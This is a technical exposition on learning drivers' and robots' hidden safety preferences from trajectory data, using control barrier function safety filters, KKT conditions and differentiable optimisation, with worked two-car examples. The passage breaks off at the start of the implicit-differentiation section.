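# Learning agents' hidden safety preferences from trajectory data through differentiable optimisation

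## The inference problem and the concepts it rests on

Inferring safety preferences from trajectory data means using a recording of how people or robots moved to work out how much room each of them keeps and how readily each gives way. For example, two cars on a motorway may have to swap lanes within a short stretch of road, and they will collide if neither driver adjusts for the other. The recording shows that one driver braked and the other went ahead, but not why. The driver who braked may be cautious and keep a wide margin around the car, or may be obliging and yield where most people would press on. Or the driver may not have been in a hurry, and would have slowed down on an empty road too.

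Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024) begin *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* with this lane swap. They sketch two ways to resolve the same conflict, in which the cars depart from their ideal paths by different amounts, and ask how to infer the division of effort from data. A margin and a readiness to yield are both safety preferences, meaning unobserved parameters of how an agent acts to stay safe. A lack of hurry belongs instead to the desired control, the action the agent would take if safety did not constrain it, which many papers call the nominal control.

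An engineer who has no numbers for these habits must assume some, and it may seem prudent to assume that everyone else will behave as badly as possible. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared that assumption with recorded driving in Boston. In the validation data, drivers violated the worst-case constraint 44% of the time, but violated a constraint that split the effort evenly between the vehicles only 8% of the time. Drivers evidently rely on one another to some degree, and a car that does not will drive differently from those around it. Estimates of who yields, and by how much, could also help analyse crashes or judge whether a robot's behaviour is socially acceptable.

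### The forward problem and its inverse

Suppose that a driver's action solves an optimisation problem. Anyone who knows the driver's preferences and the traffic situation can then compute the action; this is the forward problem. The inverse problem is to take recorded states and actions and find the parameters of the optimisation that would have produced them. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, define the pair in much these terms. Write $x$ for the situation, $u$ for the action and $\theta$ for the unknown parameters. The forward problem is

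$$\hat u(x;\theta)=\arg\min_{u}\; J(u;x,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(u;x,\theta)\le 0,$$

where $J$ is the cost of an action, $c$ expresses a constraint on it, and "arg min" means the action at which the cost is smallest. The inverse problem starts from records $(x^{(1)},u^{(1)}),\dots,(x^{(K)},u^{(K)})$ and looks for a $\theta$ that brings each prediction $\hat u(x^{(k)};\theta)$ close to the recorded $u^{(k)}$.

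Recordings do not include the true $\theta$. Ordinary supervised learning would need labels for each driver's degree of caution, and Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) point out in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* that no such labels are available. The parameters therefore have to be learned from the actions they induce. What is learned depends heavily on which optimisation the analyst writes down, and writing one takes a few standard tools.

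### State, control and dynamics

The state $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, and the control $u$ is what the agent chooses. The dynamics give the rate at which the state changes. Most of the work on this subject assumes the control-affine form

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u .$$

The term $f(x)$ describes how the state drifts when the control is zero, and $g(x)$ describes how strongly each control acts on each part of the state. Cosner and colleagues describe a car by four numbers (two for position, one each for speed and heading) and give it two controls, acceleration and turning rate. With both controls at zero, the car coasts straight ahead. For several agents, one long list holds all the states and another holds all the controls.

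Traffic data sets usually contain positions and headings but not pedal pressures. Cosner and colleagues fitted smooth curves to position and heading and differentiated them to get speed, acceleration and turning rate. The "observed actions" in the literature are therefore often estimates, with their own error, even before any inference about preferences begins.

### Quadratic programs and the KKT conditions

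The solution of a constrained optimisation problem, as Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, define it, is the point with the smallest objective value among all points that satisfy the constraints. A quadratic program is the special case with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_u\;\tfrac12 u^\top H u+q^\top u\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_i^\top u\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,p .$$

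If the objective curves upwards in every direction (the matrix $H$ is positive definite) and at least one point satisfies the constraints, the problem has exactly one solution. A model of behaviour needs a unique solution because it has to predict a single action.

A driver who would like to travel at 30 metres per second but must not exceed 25 gives the smallest possible example: minimise $\tfrac12(u-30)^2$ subject to $u\le 25$. The answer is plainly 25. The method of Lagrange multipliers reaches it by a route that still works when the answer is not plain. It adds the constraint to the objective at a price $\lambda$ per unit of excess,

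$$L(u,\lambda)=\tfrac12(u-30)^2+\lambda(u-25),$$

and sets the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero, which gives $u=30-\lambda$. At a price of zero the driver goes at 30 and breaks the limit. At a price of 5 the driver goes at 25 and just meets it. The multiplier also measures how much the limit costs: raise the limit slightly, and the minimum cost falls by about five times the increase.

The general version carries the names of Karush, who derived it in a master's thesis in 1939, and of Kuhn and Tucker, who published it in 1951. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, write out these KKT conditions for programs that keep an action close to a desired one. With the objective $\tfrac12\|u-u^{\text{des}}\|^2$ they read

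$$
\begin{aligned}
&u^\star-u^{\text{des}}+\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i a_i=0 &&\text{(stationarity)}\\
&a_i^\top u^\star\le d_i &&\text{(primal feasibility)}\\
&\lambda_i\ge 0 &&\text{(dual feasibility)}\\
&\lambda_i\,(a_i^\top u^\star-d_i)=0 &&\text{(complementary slackness)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Stationarity means that the pull towards the desired action is balanced by the push of the constraints. Primal feasibility requires the action to obey the constraints. Dual feasibility means that a constraint can push only away from what it forbids, and complementary slackness means that a constraint with room to spare does not push at all. When the objective is strictly convex and the active constraints are linearly independent, an action solves the program exactly when it and some set of multipliers satisfy all four conditions. Much of the subject relies on this equivalence, which lets an analyst replace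 the statement "this action is optimal" with a set of equations and inequalities.

A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the solution. Mestres and colleagues show that the set of active constraints divides the possible states into regions, and that an explicit formula gives the solution inside each region. The number of candidate regions grows combinatorially with the number of constraints. The driver with the speed limit has only two cases, since the speed is 30 if the limit is above 30 and equals the limit if it is below. The solution is continuous where the regions meet, but its slope can jump there.

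### Control barrier functions

Where would a limit of 25 come from, if not from a road sign? In the models that follow it comes from the other car. A control barrier function $b(x)$ is a function of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe. For the lane swap, Remy and colleagues in their 2024 paper take an ellipse around one car, with half-axes of 9.22 along the road and 1.76 across it, and let $b$ be zero on the ellipse and positive outside. The inequality that gives the function its use is

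$$\nabla b(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(b(x))\ge 0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so the barrier value can fall no faster than $\alpha(b)$. The agent may approach danger quickly when it is far away, but must approach more slowly as it gets closer. At the boundary, where $b=0$, the barrier value must not fall.

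Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the condition to a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s, which established that a system stays inside a set if and only if it never moves outwards at the boundary. This gives little guidance to a controller still some way inside the set. Some later authors required that $b$ never decrease anywhere, which is stronger than necessary because a car could then never move closer to another, however large the gap. The allowance $\alpha(b)$ lets $b$ decrease while the system is inside the set. Ames and colleagues' main result is that if $b$ is a control barrier function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output does not jump) that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set once it is there. A measure of distance qualifies as $b$ only if, in every state,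 some available control satisfies the inequality, and a fast car with weak brakes may have no such control.

Suppose the driver who wants to travel at 30 m/s is 20 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s and insists on a margin of 10 metres. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the driver chooses the speed $u$ directly. The barrier value is the gap minus the margin, $b=20-10=10$, and changes at the rate $20-u$. With $\alpha(b)=0.5\,b$, the inequality becomes $20-u\ge-5$, or $u\le 25$. At a gap of 40 metres, the limit rises to 35 and the driver can travel at the desired 30. At 10 metres, the limit is 20, the speed of the car in front. Under this $\alpha$, the distance beyond the margin takes at least about 1.4 seconds to halve.

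Real drivers set acceleration rather than speed. If $b$ depends only on positions, its first derivative contains speeds but no accelerations, so the inequality does not restrict the control. Remy and colleagues (2024) address this with a high-order barrier function, which applies the same kind of rule a second time, to $\dot b+\alpha(b)$. The result is still linear in the control. Cosner and colleagues change the barrier instead. They project both vehicles one second ahead with no acceleration or turning, and take the smallest distance between them during that second, minus a minimum distance. This barrier depends on speed and heading, so the controls affect its first derivative.

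### The safety filter

A safety filter takes a desired control and returns the permitted control closest to it:

$$u^\star=\arg\min_u\;\|u-u^{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla b(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(b(x))\ge 0 .$$

Geometrically this is a projection. If the desired control lies in the permitted set the filter leaves it alone, and otherwise moves it to the nearest point on the edge. Because the dynamics are control-affine, the constraint is linear in $u$ and the filter is a quadratic program. With a single constraint and no limits on the control, the KKT conditions solve it by hand. The solution has the form that appears in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the desired control plus a multiplier times a direction:

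$$u^\star=u^{\text{des}}+\mu\,g(x)^\top\nabla b(x),\qquad \mu=\max\!\left(0,\;-\frac{\nabla b^\top(f+g\,u^{\text{des}})+\alpha(b)}{\|g^\top\nabla b\|^2}\right).$$

The direction $g^\top\nabla b$ is the one in which a change of control improves safety most. The numerator of $\mu$ is the amount by which the desired control breaks the rule, and the denominator measures how much a correction improves safety. For the following driver, a speed of 30 metres per second would close the gap at 10 metres per second, but the rule allows only 5. The driver therefore slows by the difference, 5 metres per second.

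So far only one driver adjusts. Remy and colleagues (2024) model interactions by applying the filter to all agents at once. The objective adds up every agent's squared deviation from its desired control, and all agents share the constraint. Suppose the front driver can also adjust and has a desired speed of 20 metres per second. The gap may still shrink at no more than 5 metres per second, so the joint filter splits the required change equally, with the front car speeding up to 22.5 and the rear car slowing to 27.5. This filter cannot represent one driver yielding more than the other. If the recording shows the rear car at 25 and the front car still at 20, the model needs a parameter that can make the split unequal, such as a separate penalty on each agent's deviation.

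### The inner and outer problem

Once the filter contains an unknown parameter $\theta$, fitting it means solving one optimisation inside another. The inner problem is the filter, which predicts an action for each recorded situation. The outer problem adjusts $\theta$ until the predictions match the recording as well as they can:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta\big(u^{(k)},\,\hat u(x^{(k)};\theta)\big),$$

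where $\Delta$ is some measure of the discrepancy between two actions, for example the squared difference. Suppose the unknown is the following driver's margin, and the recording has that driver at 24 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres. A guess of 10 metres for the margin predicts 25, which is too fast. A guess of 12 predicts $20+0.5\times 8=24$, and the discrepancy vanishes. With thousands of records no single value fits them all, and the outer problem settles for the value with the smallest average error.

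Each trial value of $\theta$ requires solving the inner problem for every record in the batch. These problems are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. In Remy and colleagues' 2024 synthetic tests, computing time grew linearly with batch size. Gradient descent also requires the rate at which the filter's output changes with $\theta$ to determine which way to move $\theta$, and differentiable optimisation computes this rate.

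Before solving the outer problem, the analyst must specify the dynamics, the barrier, often $\alpha$, and, most importantly, the desired control. Remy and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that the desired control is not typically known. For the lane swaps, they built one by hand from simple rules: a driver steers harder towards the other lane the further the car has travelled along the road, a car that is ahead tends to accelerate away, and a car that is behind holds its speed. If such a rule is wrong for some driver, the error carries over into the fitted preference. Cosner and colleagues describe the underlying question as whether an agent acted as it did because it wanted to or because it had to.

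### Why a filter serves as a model of people

The filter is an as-if model, since drivers do not actually solve quadratic programs. Its justification is that it is convenient and interpretable. A barrier function, a desired control and a handful of numbers describe the whole interaction, and those numbers have a plain meaning, unlike the weights of a large neural network trained to predict trajectories. The filter also takes little computation to solve, which matters because the outer problem requires solving it at every training step. Remy and colleagues (2024) justify the choice of barrier functions by their "simple but descriptive nature".

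Another interpretable model assigns each agent a social value orientation, a number that fixes how much weight the agent gives to other people's welfare in its own objective. In their 2026 paper, Remy and colleagues object that this presupposes knowledge of everyone's objectives, that the weight is hard to interpret because an objective mixes safety with effort and task goals, and that the approach assumes people are (noisily) optimal decision-makers. These objections are fair, but they also partly apply to the filter, which treats the recorded action as the solution of an optimisation and needs a desired control that summarises the agent's objective. The filter also considers only a single instant. If a driver eases off early because the next junction looks busy, the barrier inequality does not capture that reason, so the model can represent it only through the desired control. The filter's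 advantage is limited to giving safety its own constraint, separate from the agent's other aims, so that a parameter attached to that constraint is at least about safety.

Modelling people in this way does not guarantee that they are safe. The theorem on barrier functions applies to controllers that satisfy the inequality at every moment, and people may not. A valid barrier function is also hard to find. Remy and colleagues (2024) therefore choose a plausible one and soften the constraint. They require the left-hand side of the inequality to be at least $-\epsilon$ instead of zero, and add a penalty on $\epsilon^2$ to the objective, so the predicted action can break the original constraint but is penalised for doing so. They see no harm in losing the guarantee, because they want to measure how far each agent deviates from its desired control, not to drive a car. This is reasonable for describing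 human behaviour. An analyst can also apply a barrier model to a collision, as Cosner and colleagues do with two crash scenes, to see which vehicle broke the constraint and when. But it would be a mistake to argue that a robot is safe because the people around it will behave as the fitted filter predicts.

### Earlier work

The idea of inferring an optimiser's parameters from its behaviour predates barrier functions. Inverse optimal control, as *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) formulates it, recovers the parameters of a cost function for which an expert's policy is optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly seeks a reward function; Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng used it for apprenticeship learning in 2004. Most of this work placed the unknown in the objective, as Papadimitriou and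 Li observe of inverse optimisation generally. Constraint learning treats the objective as known, or nearly known, and looks for the unknown in the constraint. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) describes how to learn a whole barrier function from safe trajectories. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) divide current methods into those that use the KKT conditions and those derived from reinforcement learning. Differentiable optimisation layers came from deep learning. OptNet made the solution of a quadratic program a neural network layer that training can pass through, and BarrierNet did the same with control barrier functions. *DiffCVaR* (2026) applies differentiable barrier functions to reinforcement learning that adapts to risk. In 2024, Remy and colleagues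 applied the technique to recorded behaviour, using a differentiable filter to represent the people observed.

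## Writing a safety preference as a parameter

A joint filter that splits every conflict evenly needs at least one more parameter to represent one driver yielding more than another. That parameter can go in the objective, in the barrier inequality, in the barrier function itself, or in a reward that the agent tries to maximise. Each place suits some habits but cannot represent others. Two of the best-known versions also use the same Greek letter for quantities whose scales run in opposite directions.

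A small example makes the versions easier to compare. Two cars drive towards each other on a line, and each driver sets the speed directly. Remy and colleagues (2024) use such a pair with the barrier $b=(x_1-x_2)^2-1$, which keeps the cars at least one unit apart, and with $\alpha(b)=b$. Suppose $x_1-x_2=-2$, so that $b=3$. The barrier value changes at the rate $2(x_1-x_2)(u_1-u_2)=-4(u_1-u_2)$, and the barrier inequality becomes

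$$-4(u_1-u_2)+3\ge 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u_1-u_2\le 0.75 .$$

If both drivers applied their desired controls, $1$ and $-1$, the gap would close at 2 units per second, so together they must reduce that rate by 1.25. The inequality fixes the total reduction but not how the drivers split it.

### Deviation weights in a joint filter

Remy and colleagues put the preference in the objective. Each agent gets a deviation weight $w_i$, a penalty on its departure from its desired control, and the filter becomes

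$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_1,\dots,u_N,\,\epsilon}\;&\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(w_i\|u_i-u_i^{\text{des}}\|^2+\beta_1\|u_i\|^2\Big)+\beta_2\epsilon^2\\
\text{subject to}\;&\nabla b^\top\Big(f+\sum_{i=1}^N g_iu_i\Big)+\alpha(b)\ge-\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\ge 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

together with any limits on the controls. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. A large weight makes deviation expensive, so the agent gives way less.

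Leave out the $\beta_1$ term and the slack $\epsilon$ for the moment. Let $d_1=1-u_1$ and $d_2=u_2+1$ be the amounts of speed that the two drivers give up. The filter minimises $w_1d_1^2+w_2d_2^2$ subject to $d_1+d_2=1.25$, and at the minimum the marginal costs are equal, $w_1d_1=w_2d_2$. With $w_2=1-w_1$ this gives

$$d_1=1.25\,(1-w_1),\qquad d_2=1.25\,w_1 .$$

For $w_1=0.2$, car 1 reduces its speed by 1 and car 2 by 0.25, so the controls are $0$ and $-0.75$. Car 1 stops, and car 2 keeps approaching at three quarters of its desired speed.

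Multiplying both weights by ten makes the objective ten times larger everywhere but does not move its minimum. Weights of 2 and 8 therefore predict exactly the same behaviour as 0.2 and 0.8, and no recording could be used to distinguish them. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes this ambiguity. It also makes the meaning of a weight depend on the number of drivers, so 0.2 indicates a yielding driver in a group of two but an average one in a group of five.

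Agents with equal weights may still make unequal efforts. In the general problem, still without the extra terms, agent $i$ deviates from its desired control by an amount proportional to $g_i^\top\nabla b/w_i$. If one agent's control affects the barrier twice as strongly as another's, then at equal weights that agent deviates twice as much and contributes four times as much to safety. The weight measures an agent's willingness to deviate, but its contribution to safety also depends on how strongly its control affects the barrier.

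The $\beta_1$ term covers an awkward case. If $w_1=0$, deviation costs car 1 nothing, and every speed from $-0.25$ downwards is equally good. A small penalty on the size of the control selects one of them. But the penalty also has a side effect, which completing the square brings out:

$$w\|u-u^{\text{des}}\|^2+\beta_1\|u\|^2=(w+\beta_1)\Big\|u-\tfrac{w}{w+\beta_1}u^{\text{des}}\Big\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

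The agent acts as if it had a larger weight and a desired control nearer to zero, even when there is no danger. Remy and colleagues set $\beta_1=0.1$ for their driving data. With that value and $w_1=0.2$, the model predicts that car 1 would travel at 0.67 on an empty road instead of the desired 1, and in the conflict the controls become about $0.06$ and $-0.69$. The overall scale of the weights also matters, since regularisation would shrink the desired controls much less if the weights were 2 and 8. The rule that weights sum to one therefore becomes a modelling assumption rather than just a convention.

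Remy and colleagues (2026) point out that a weight could even be negative. The formula above shows that the objective would stay convex as long as $w_i>-\beta_1$, but the effective desired control would reverse direction, and the agent would move away from what it supposedly wants. A negative fitted weight probably means that the analyst chose the wrong desired control.

The slack can also take up some of the 1.25, subject to a penalty weight $\beta_2$, which was 600 in the driving experiments. With that weight, in the two-car example at $w_1=0.2$ and with $\beta_1$ still zero, the slack would take up only about one part in 60,000 of the total. The slack matters when the control limits leave no action that satisfies the inequality.

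Deviation weights determine how agents share the adjustment needed to resolve a conflict, but not how much adjustment the constraint requires. With the extra terms turned off, the predicted action lies on the edge of the permitted set whenever the constraint is active, so no choice of weights can represent two cautious drivers who both leave more room than necessary. When the desired controls are already safe, the weights have no effect.

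### Additive shares of the barrier inequality

Cosner and colleagues move the preference into the constraint. They split the barrier inequality into one inequality per agent and adjust each by a share $s_i(x)$, which may depend on the situation:

$$\nabla b^\top g_iu_i+\tfrac1N\big(\nabla b^\top f+\alpha(b)\big)\ge s_i(x),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^N s_i(x)\ge 0 .$$

When every agent's share is zero, the split is even. A positive share tightens an agent's own constraint, so the agent must do more, and a negative share relaxes the constraint.

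The proof that this preserves joint safety takes one line. Add up the $N$ inequalities. The $N$ fractions $\tfrac1N$ make a whole, and the sum is

$$\nabla b^\top\Big(f+\sum_i g_iu_i\Big)+\alpha(b)\;\ge\;\sum_i s_i(x)\;\ge\;0,$$

which is the barrier inequality for the whole group. The ordinary barrier theorem then applies. The argument does assume that every agent has a control that satisfies its own inequality, and that every agent uses one.

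In the two-car example, the individual constraints are $u_1\le 0.375-s_1/4$ and $u_2\ge-0.375+s_2/4$. An even split allows each car to approach at 0.375. To reproduce the earlier outcome of $0$ and $-0.75$, the shares must be $s_1=1.5$ and $s_2=-1.5$. Car 1, which yields, has the small deviation weight and the large share. Both papers write their parameter as $\gamma$ and call it a responsibility allocation, but a large $\gamma$ means less responsibility in the 2024 paper and more in the 2023 paper.

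Unlike weights, shares can represent two drivers who are both more careful than safety requires, because the sum of the shares may exceed zero. With $s_1=s_2=0.5$, the gap closes at no more than 0.5, although the joint inequality would allow 0.75. However, one agent cannot use room that the other leaves unused. If car 1's desired speed is zero and car 2's desired approach speed is 0.7, the combination is safe and the joint filter changes neither speed, but an even split still makes car 2 slow to 0.375. A share also has the units of the barrier's rate of change, so doubling $b$ (with a linear $\alpha$) doubles every share. Shares fitted with different barriers are therefore not comparable.

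An alternative is to multiply instead of add. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, model agents that choose their velocity directly, and give each agent in a pair a fraction $\omega_i$ of the allowance:

$$-\nabla b^\top g_iu_i\le\omega_i\,\alpha(b),\qquad \omega_1+\omega_2=1 .$$

Here a larger fraction means that the agent gives way less. In the example the cars may approach at $0.75\,\omega_1$ and $0.75\,\omega_2$, so fractions of 0 and 1 again give $0$ and $-0.75$. Additive shares of $2.5$ and $-2.5$ can make car 1 reverse to let car 2 through at full speed, but fractions cannot. Cosner and colleagues chose an additive term because the multiplicative one suits only systems that stay put when the controls are zero. A coasting car keeps moving, and if it coasts towards danger fast enough, the total allowance turns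 negative. A larger fraction then means that the agent must give way more.

### The margin function

The function $\alpha$ limits how fast agents may approach the boundary, and drivers plausibly differ in this. Chavez Armijos, Berntorp and Di Cairano (2025), in *Safe Interactive Motion Planning by Differentiable Optimal Control and Online Preference Learning*, study an automated car that changes lanes among human drivers. For each pair of vehicles they write $\alpha$ as an odd polynomial with unknown coefficients:

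$$\alpha_{ij}(b)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\theta_{2k+1}\,b^{\,2k+1}.$$

Odd powers keep the sign of $b$, so if the coefficients are non-negative and at least one is positive, $\alpha$ increases and passes through zero, as a barrier condition requires. Inside the forbidden region $b$ is negative, so $\alpha$ is negative too, and the inequality forces the vehicles apart.

The paper's inequality implies that a larger $\alpha$ is less cautious, although the paper describes it as more cautious. The barrier's rate of change must be at least $-\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ permits a faster approach. Under the standard reading, which Kim (2026) gives in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a steep $\alpha$ is aggressive and a shallow one makes the system slow down far from danger. In the two-car example with $\alpha(b)=\theta_1b$, the cars may close at $0.75\,\theta_1$. The speed they must give up is 1.25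 when $\theta_1=1$, 0.5 when $\theta_1=2$ and 1.625 when $\theta_1=0.5$. Kim adds that a steep $\alpha$ leaves the braking until late, when it may require more force than the vehicle can produce. A model with a steep fitted $\alpha$ can therefore predict actions that no driver could carry out.

Higher powers of $b$ let caution vary with distance. The function $\tfrac12b+\tfrac1{18}b^3$ equals 3 at $b=3$, as $\alpha(b)=b$ does, but at $b=1$ it equals 0.56 instead of 1. A driver with this margin function behaves like the original driver at the current gap and more cautiously at smaller gaps.

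Every such function is zero at $b=0$, so $\alpha$ cannot change the minimum distance allowed between the cars. Because $\alpha$ applies to the pair, it also doesn't indicate which driver should brake. Chavez Armijos and colleagues therefore keep separate penalties on each driver's deviation in the objective. These penalties are matrices, so unlike a single deviation weight, they can penalise steering and braking differently. Their method estimates the parameters while the car drives, which the discussion of changing preferences covers.

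### The forbidden region

A driver who insists on more room has, in effect, a larger forbidden region. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, use a barrier with an explicit centre, shape and size:

$$b(p)=(p-c)^\top Q\,(p-c)-r^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the agent's position, $c$ the centre of the region, $r$ a safety radius and $Q$ a positive definite matrix. A larger $r$ means a wider berth. A larger entry on the diagonal of a diagonal $Q$ makes the region narrower in that direction, because the half-axis is $r$ divided by the square root of the entry.

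In their running example, two robots carry furniture, and only one of them knows about an obstacle. The other must infer the obstacle's centre $c$ from its partner's swerves. The unknown here is a fact about the world rather than a preference, but the same formula covers a preference if $r$ or $Q$ is unknown instead. Their filter works in discrete time and requires the barrier value at the next step to be at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the current one. This is a third meaning of $\gamma$, under which a larger value allows a faster approach.

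The radius and the margin function are easy to confuse at a single moment. If the drivers in the two-car example keep a minimum distance of 1.5 instead of 1, the barrier value falls to 1.75 and they may approach each other at no more than 0.44. A minimum distance of 1 with a slope $\theta_1$ of about 0.58 gives the same limit. The limits differ as the cars get closer. When the cars are 1.5 apart, drivers with the larger minimum distance may not get any closer, while those with the smaller one may still approach at about 0.24.

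Position alone is a poor basis for the region when vehicles have inertia. Kim notes that a body moving towards a wall at speed $v$, with braking limited to $a_{\max}$, needs a distance of $v^2/(2a_{\max})$ to stop, so a region defined only by distance excludes some states from which a collision is unavoidable. Chavez Armijos and colleagues use an ellipse whose half-axis along the road grows with the speed difference. With their numbers, its length is $1+(\Delta v)^2/5$ metres, or 4.2 metres at a difference of 4 metres per second. They set these numbers by hand, but an analyst could treat the constant term as unknown and interpret it as a personal margin.

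Like $\alpha$, the size of a shared region determines how much the agents must adjust together and leaves the division to something else.

### The weight on another agent's reward

The oldest of these parameters, social value orientation, comes from social psychology. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle $\varphi$ and give driver 1 the utility

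$$G_1=\cos(\varphi_1)\,R_1+\sin(\varphi_1)\,R_2,$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards of the two drivers. An angle of 0 is egoistic and one of 45 degrees is prosocial, with both rewards counting equally. At 90 degrees the driver is altruistic and considers only the other's reward. At −45 degrees the driver is competitive and tries to come out ahead. Each driver maximises utility given what the others do, and the predicted behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

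In one special case the angle is a deviation weight in disguise. Suppose each driver's reward is simply minus the squared deviation from the desired control, and driver 1 picks both controls subject to the shared constraint. Maximising $G_1$ is then the weighted filter with

$$w_1=\frac{\cos\varphi_1}{\cos\varphi_1+\sin\varphi_1}.$$

The weight of 0.2 in the example corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, and an even split corresponds to 45 degrees. A competitive angle puts a negative weight on the other car, which the 2024 filter does not allow. The correspondence no longer holds if the rewards contain anything else or if each driver chooses separately.

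In practice the reward functions contain other terms, and Schwarting and colleagues list delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars as possibilities. They learn the functions from recordings of US Highway 101. They tested the model on 92 merges, against a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The squared error in predicted position was 5% lower than the baseline's when all drivers were egoistic players in the game, 18% lower with the best constant angle for each interaction, and 25% lower when the model re-estimated the angle during the merge.

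Most of the gain thus came from letting the angle differ from zero, which is decent evidence that egoism is a bad model of merging, but weaker evidence that the angle measures a personal trait. In one merge, the estimate for the driver in the target lane starts egoistic, becomes more prosocial as the driver drops back, and returns to egoistic after the other car merges, all within seconds. An angle that changes this fast is closer to a description of the manoeuvre than of the driver. Schwarting and colleagues also note that the angle can be estimated only while the interaction affects the drivers.

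Remy and colleagues also argued in 2024 that this approach applies to only two agents. That argument is weak because, although the formula above is for two, Schwarting and colleagues set up their game for any number of agents and simulated a left turn across three oncoming cars. The 2026 paper does not repeat the objection. The need to know everyone's rewards is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, since they can be learned from data, though the learned rewards have their own errors. The objection that a reward mixes safety with other aims is harder to answer. A driver who brakes for a merging car may care about the other driver's progress, or may only want to avoid damage to their own car. If the driver's own reward includes distance between cars, a purely selfish driver brakes too, so the angle depends on how much of the braking the learned reward already explains.

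Lyu and colleagues keep the angle but attach it to the safety constraint. They start from a score $e_i\ge 0$ for each agent, higher for more altruistic agents, and compute

$$\varphi_i=\frac{e_i}{e_i+e_j}\cdot 90^\circ,\qquad \omega_i=\cos^2\varphi_i .$$

The two angles add up to 90 degrees, so their squared cosines add up to one and the fractions cover exactly the shared allowance. Two equally altruistic agents each get 45 degrees and split the effort evenly, however high their scores. The constraint does not require knowing anyone's reward, but Lyu and colleagues take the scores as given rather than inferring them from behaviour.

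The table sets out the direction of each parameter, with the symbols of the original papers.

| Parameter | Source | Original symbol | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation weight | Remy and colleagues | $\gamma_i$ | The agent gives way less |
| Additive share | Cosner and colleagues | $\gamma(i,x)$ | The agent gives way more |
| Fraction of the allowance | Lyu and colleagues | $\omega_i$ | The agent gives way less |
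| Coefficient of the margin function | Chavez Armijos and colleagues | $\theta_{2k+1}$ | The pair may approach faster |
| Safety radius | Nguyen and colleagues | $r$ | The agent keeps farther away |
| Social value orientation, from 0 to 90 degrees | Schwarting and colleagues | $\varphi_i$ | The other agent's reward counts for more |

### From two agents to many

A barrier function for a whole crowd is hard to write down, so most methods build one from pairs of agents. In their 2024 test with six agents, Remy and colleagues used a single barrier for the closest pair. In their 2026 paper, they call this flawed because it does not treat every interacting pair equally.

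Suppose a third car follows 2.5 units behind car 1 and has a desired speed of 1.25. The same barrier limits its closing speed on car 1 to 1.05. At the desired speeds it closes at only 0.25, which is within the limit. Cars 1 and 2 are the closest pair, and a filter that applies the barrier only to them stops car 1, as before. Car 3 then closes on car 1 at 1.25, which exceeds the limit.

The 2026 filter imposes the barrier inequality on all pairs at once. It stacks them as

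$$G\mathbf u+\mathbf h\ge-\epsilon\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf u$ lists all the controls, each row of $G$ and $\mathbf h$ belongs to one pair, and a row has non-zero entries in $G$ only for the controls of those two agents. With $N$ agents there are $N(N-1)/2$ rows, or 15 for six agents. In the three-car example, with weights in the proportion 1 : 4 : 1 and no regularisation or slack, cars 1, 2 and 3 give up about 0.97, 0.28 and 0.17. Car 2 now gives up more than the 0.25 it gave up before, although its weight relative to car 1 is the same. Stopping car 1 has become more costly because it forces car 3 to brake, and part of that cost falls on car 2.

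All rows share the slack $\epsilon$, so if one pair cannot satisfy its inequality, the filter relaxes the limit for every other pair by the same amount. Each agent also has one weight for all of its conflicts. A driver who yields to cyclists but never to vans therefore needs different weights in different scenes, and no single weight describes both habits when a cyclist and a van are present together. Cosner and colleagues apply their constraint to each pair separately, with $N=2$, so a driver can have a different share towards each neighbour. This represents the selective driver easily but requires learning many more parameters.

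## Differentiating through the safety optimisation

An analyst could estimate how fast the predicted actions change with any of these parameters by solving the filter, changing the parameter slightly, and solving again. This takes an extra solve for each parameter, which is acceptable for a single deviation weight but not when a neural network with thousands of internal parameters computes that weight from the traffic situation. Implicit differentiation avoids the extra solves by calculating how the solution must change for the KKT conditions to keep holding as the parameters change.

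### From the KKT conditions to a linear system

Write the filter as a quadratic program with all its constraints stacked into one matrix inequality:

$$\min_u\;\tfrac12u^\top Hu+q^\top u\quad\text{subject to}\quad Au\le d .$$

Any of $H$, $q$, $A$ and $d$ may depend on the parameter $\theta$. The KKT conditions contain two sets of equations, stationarity and complementary slackness:

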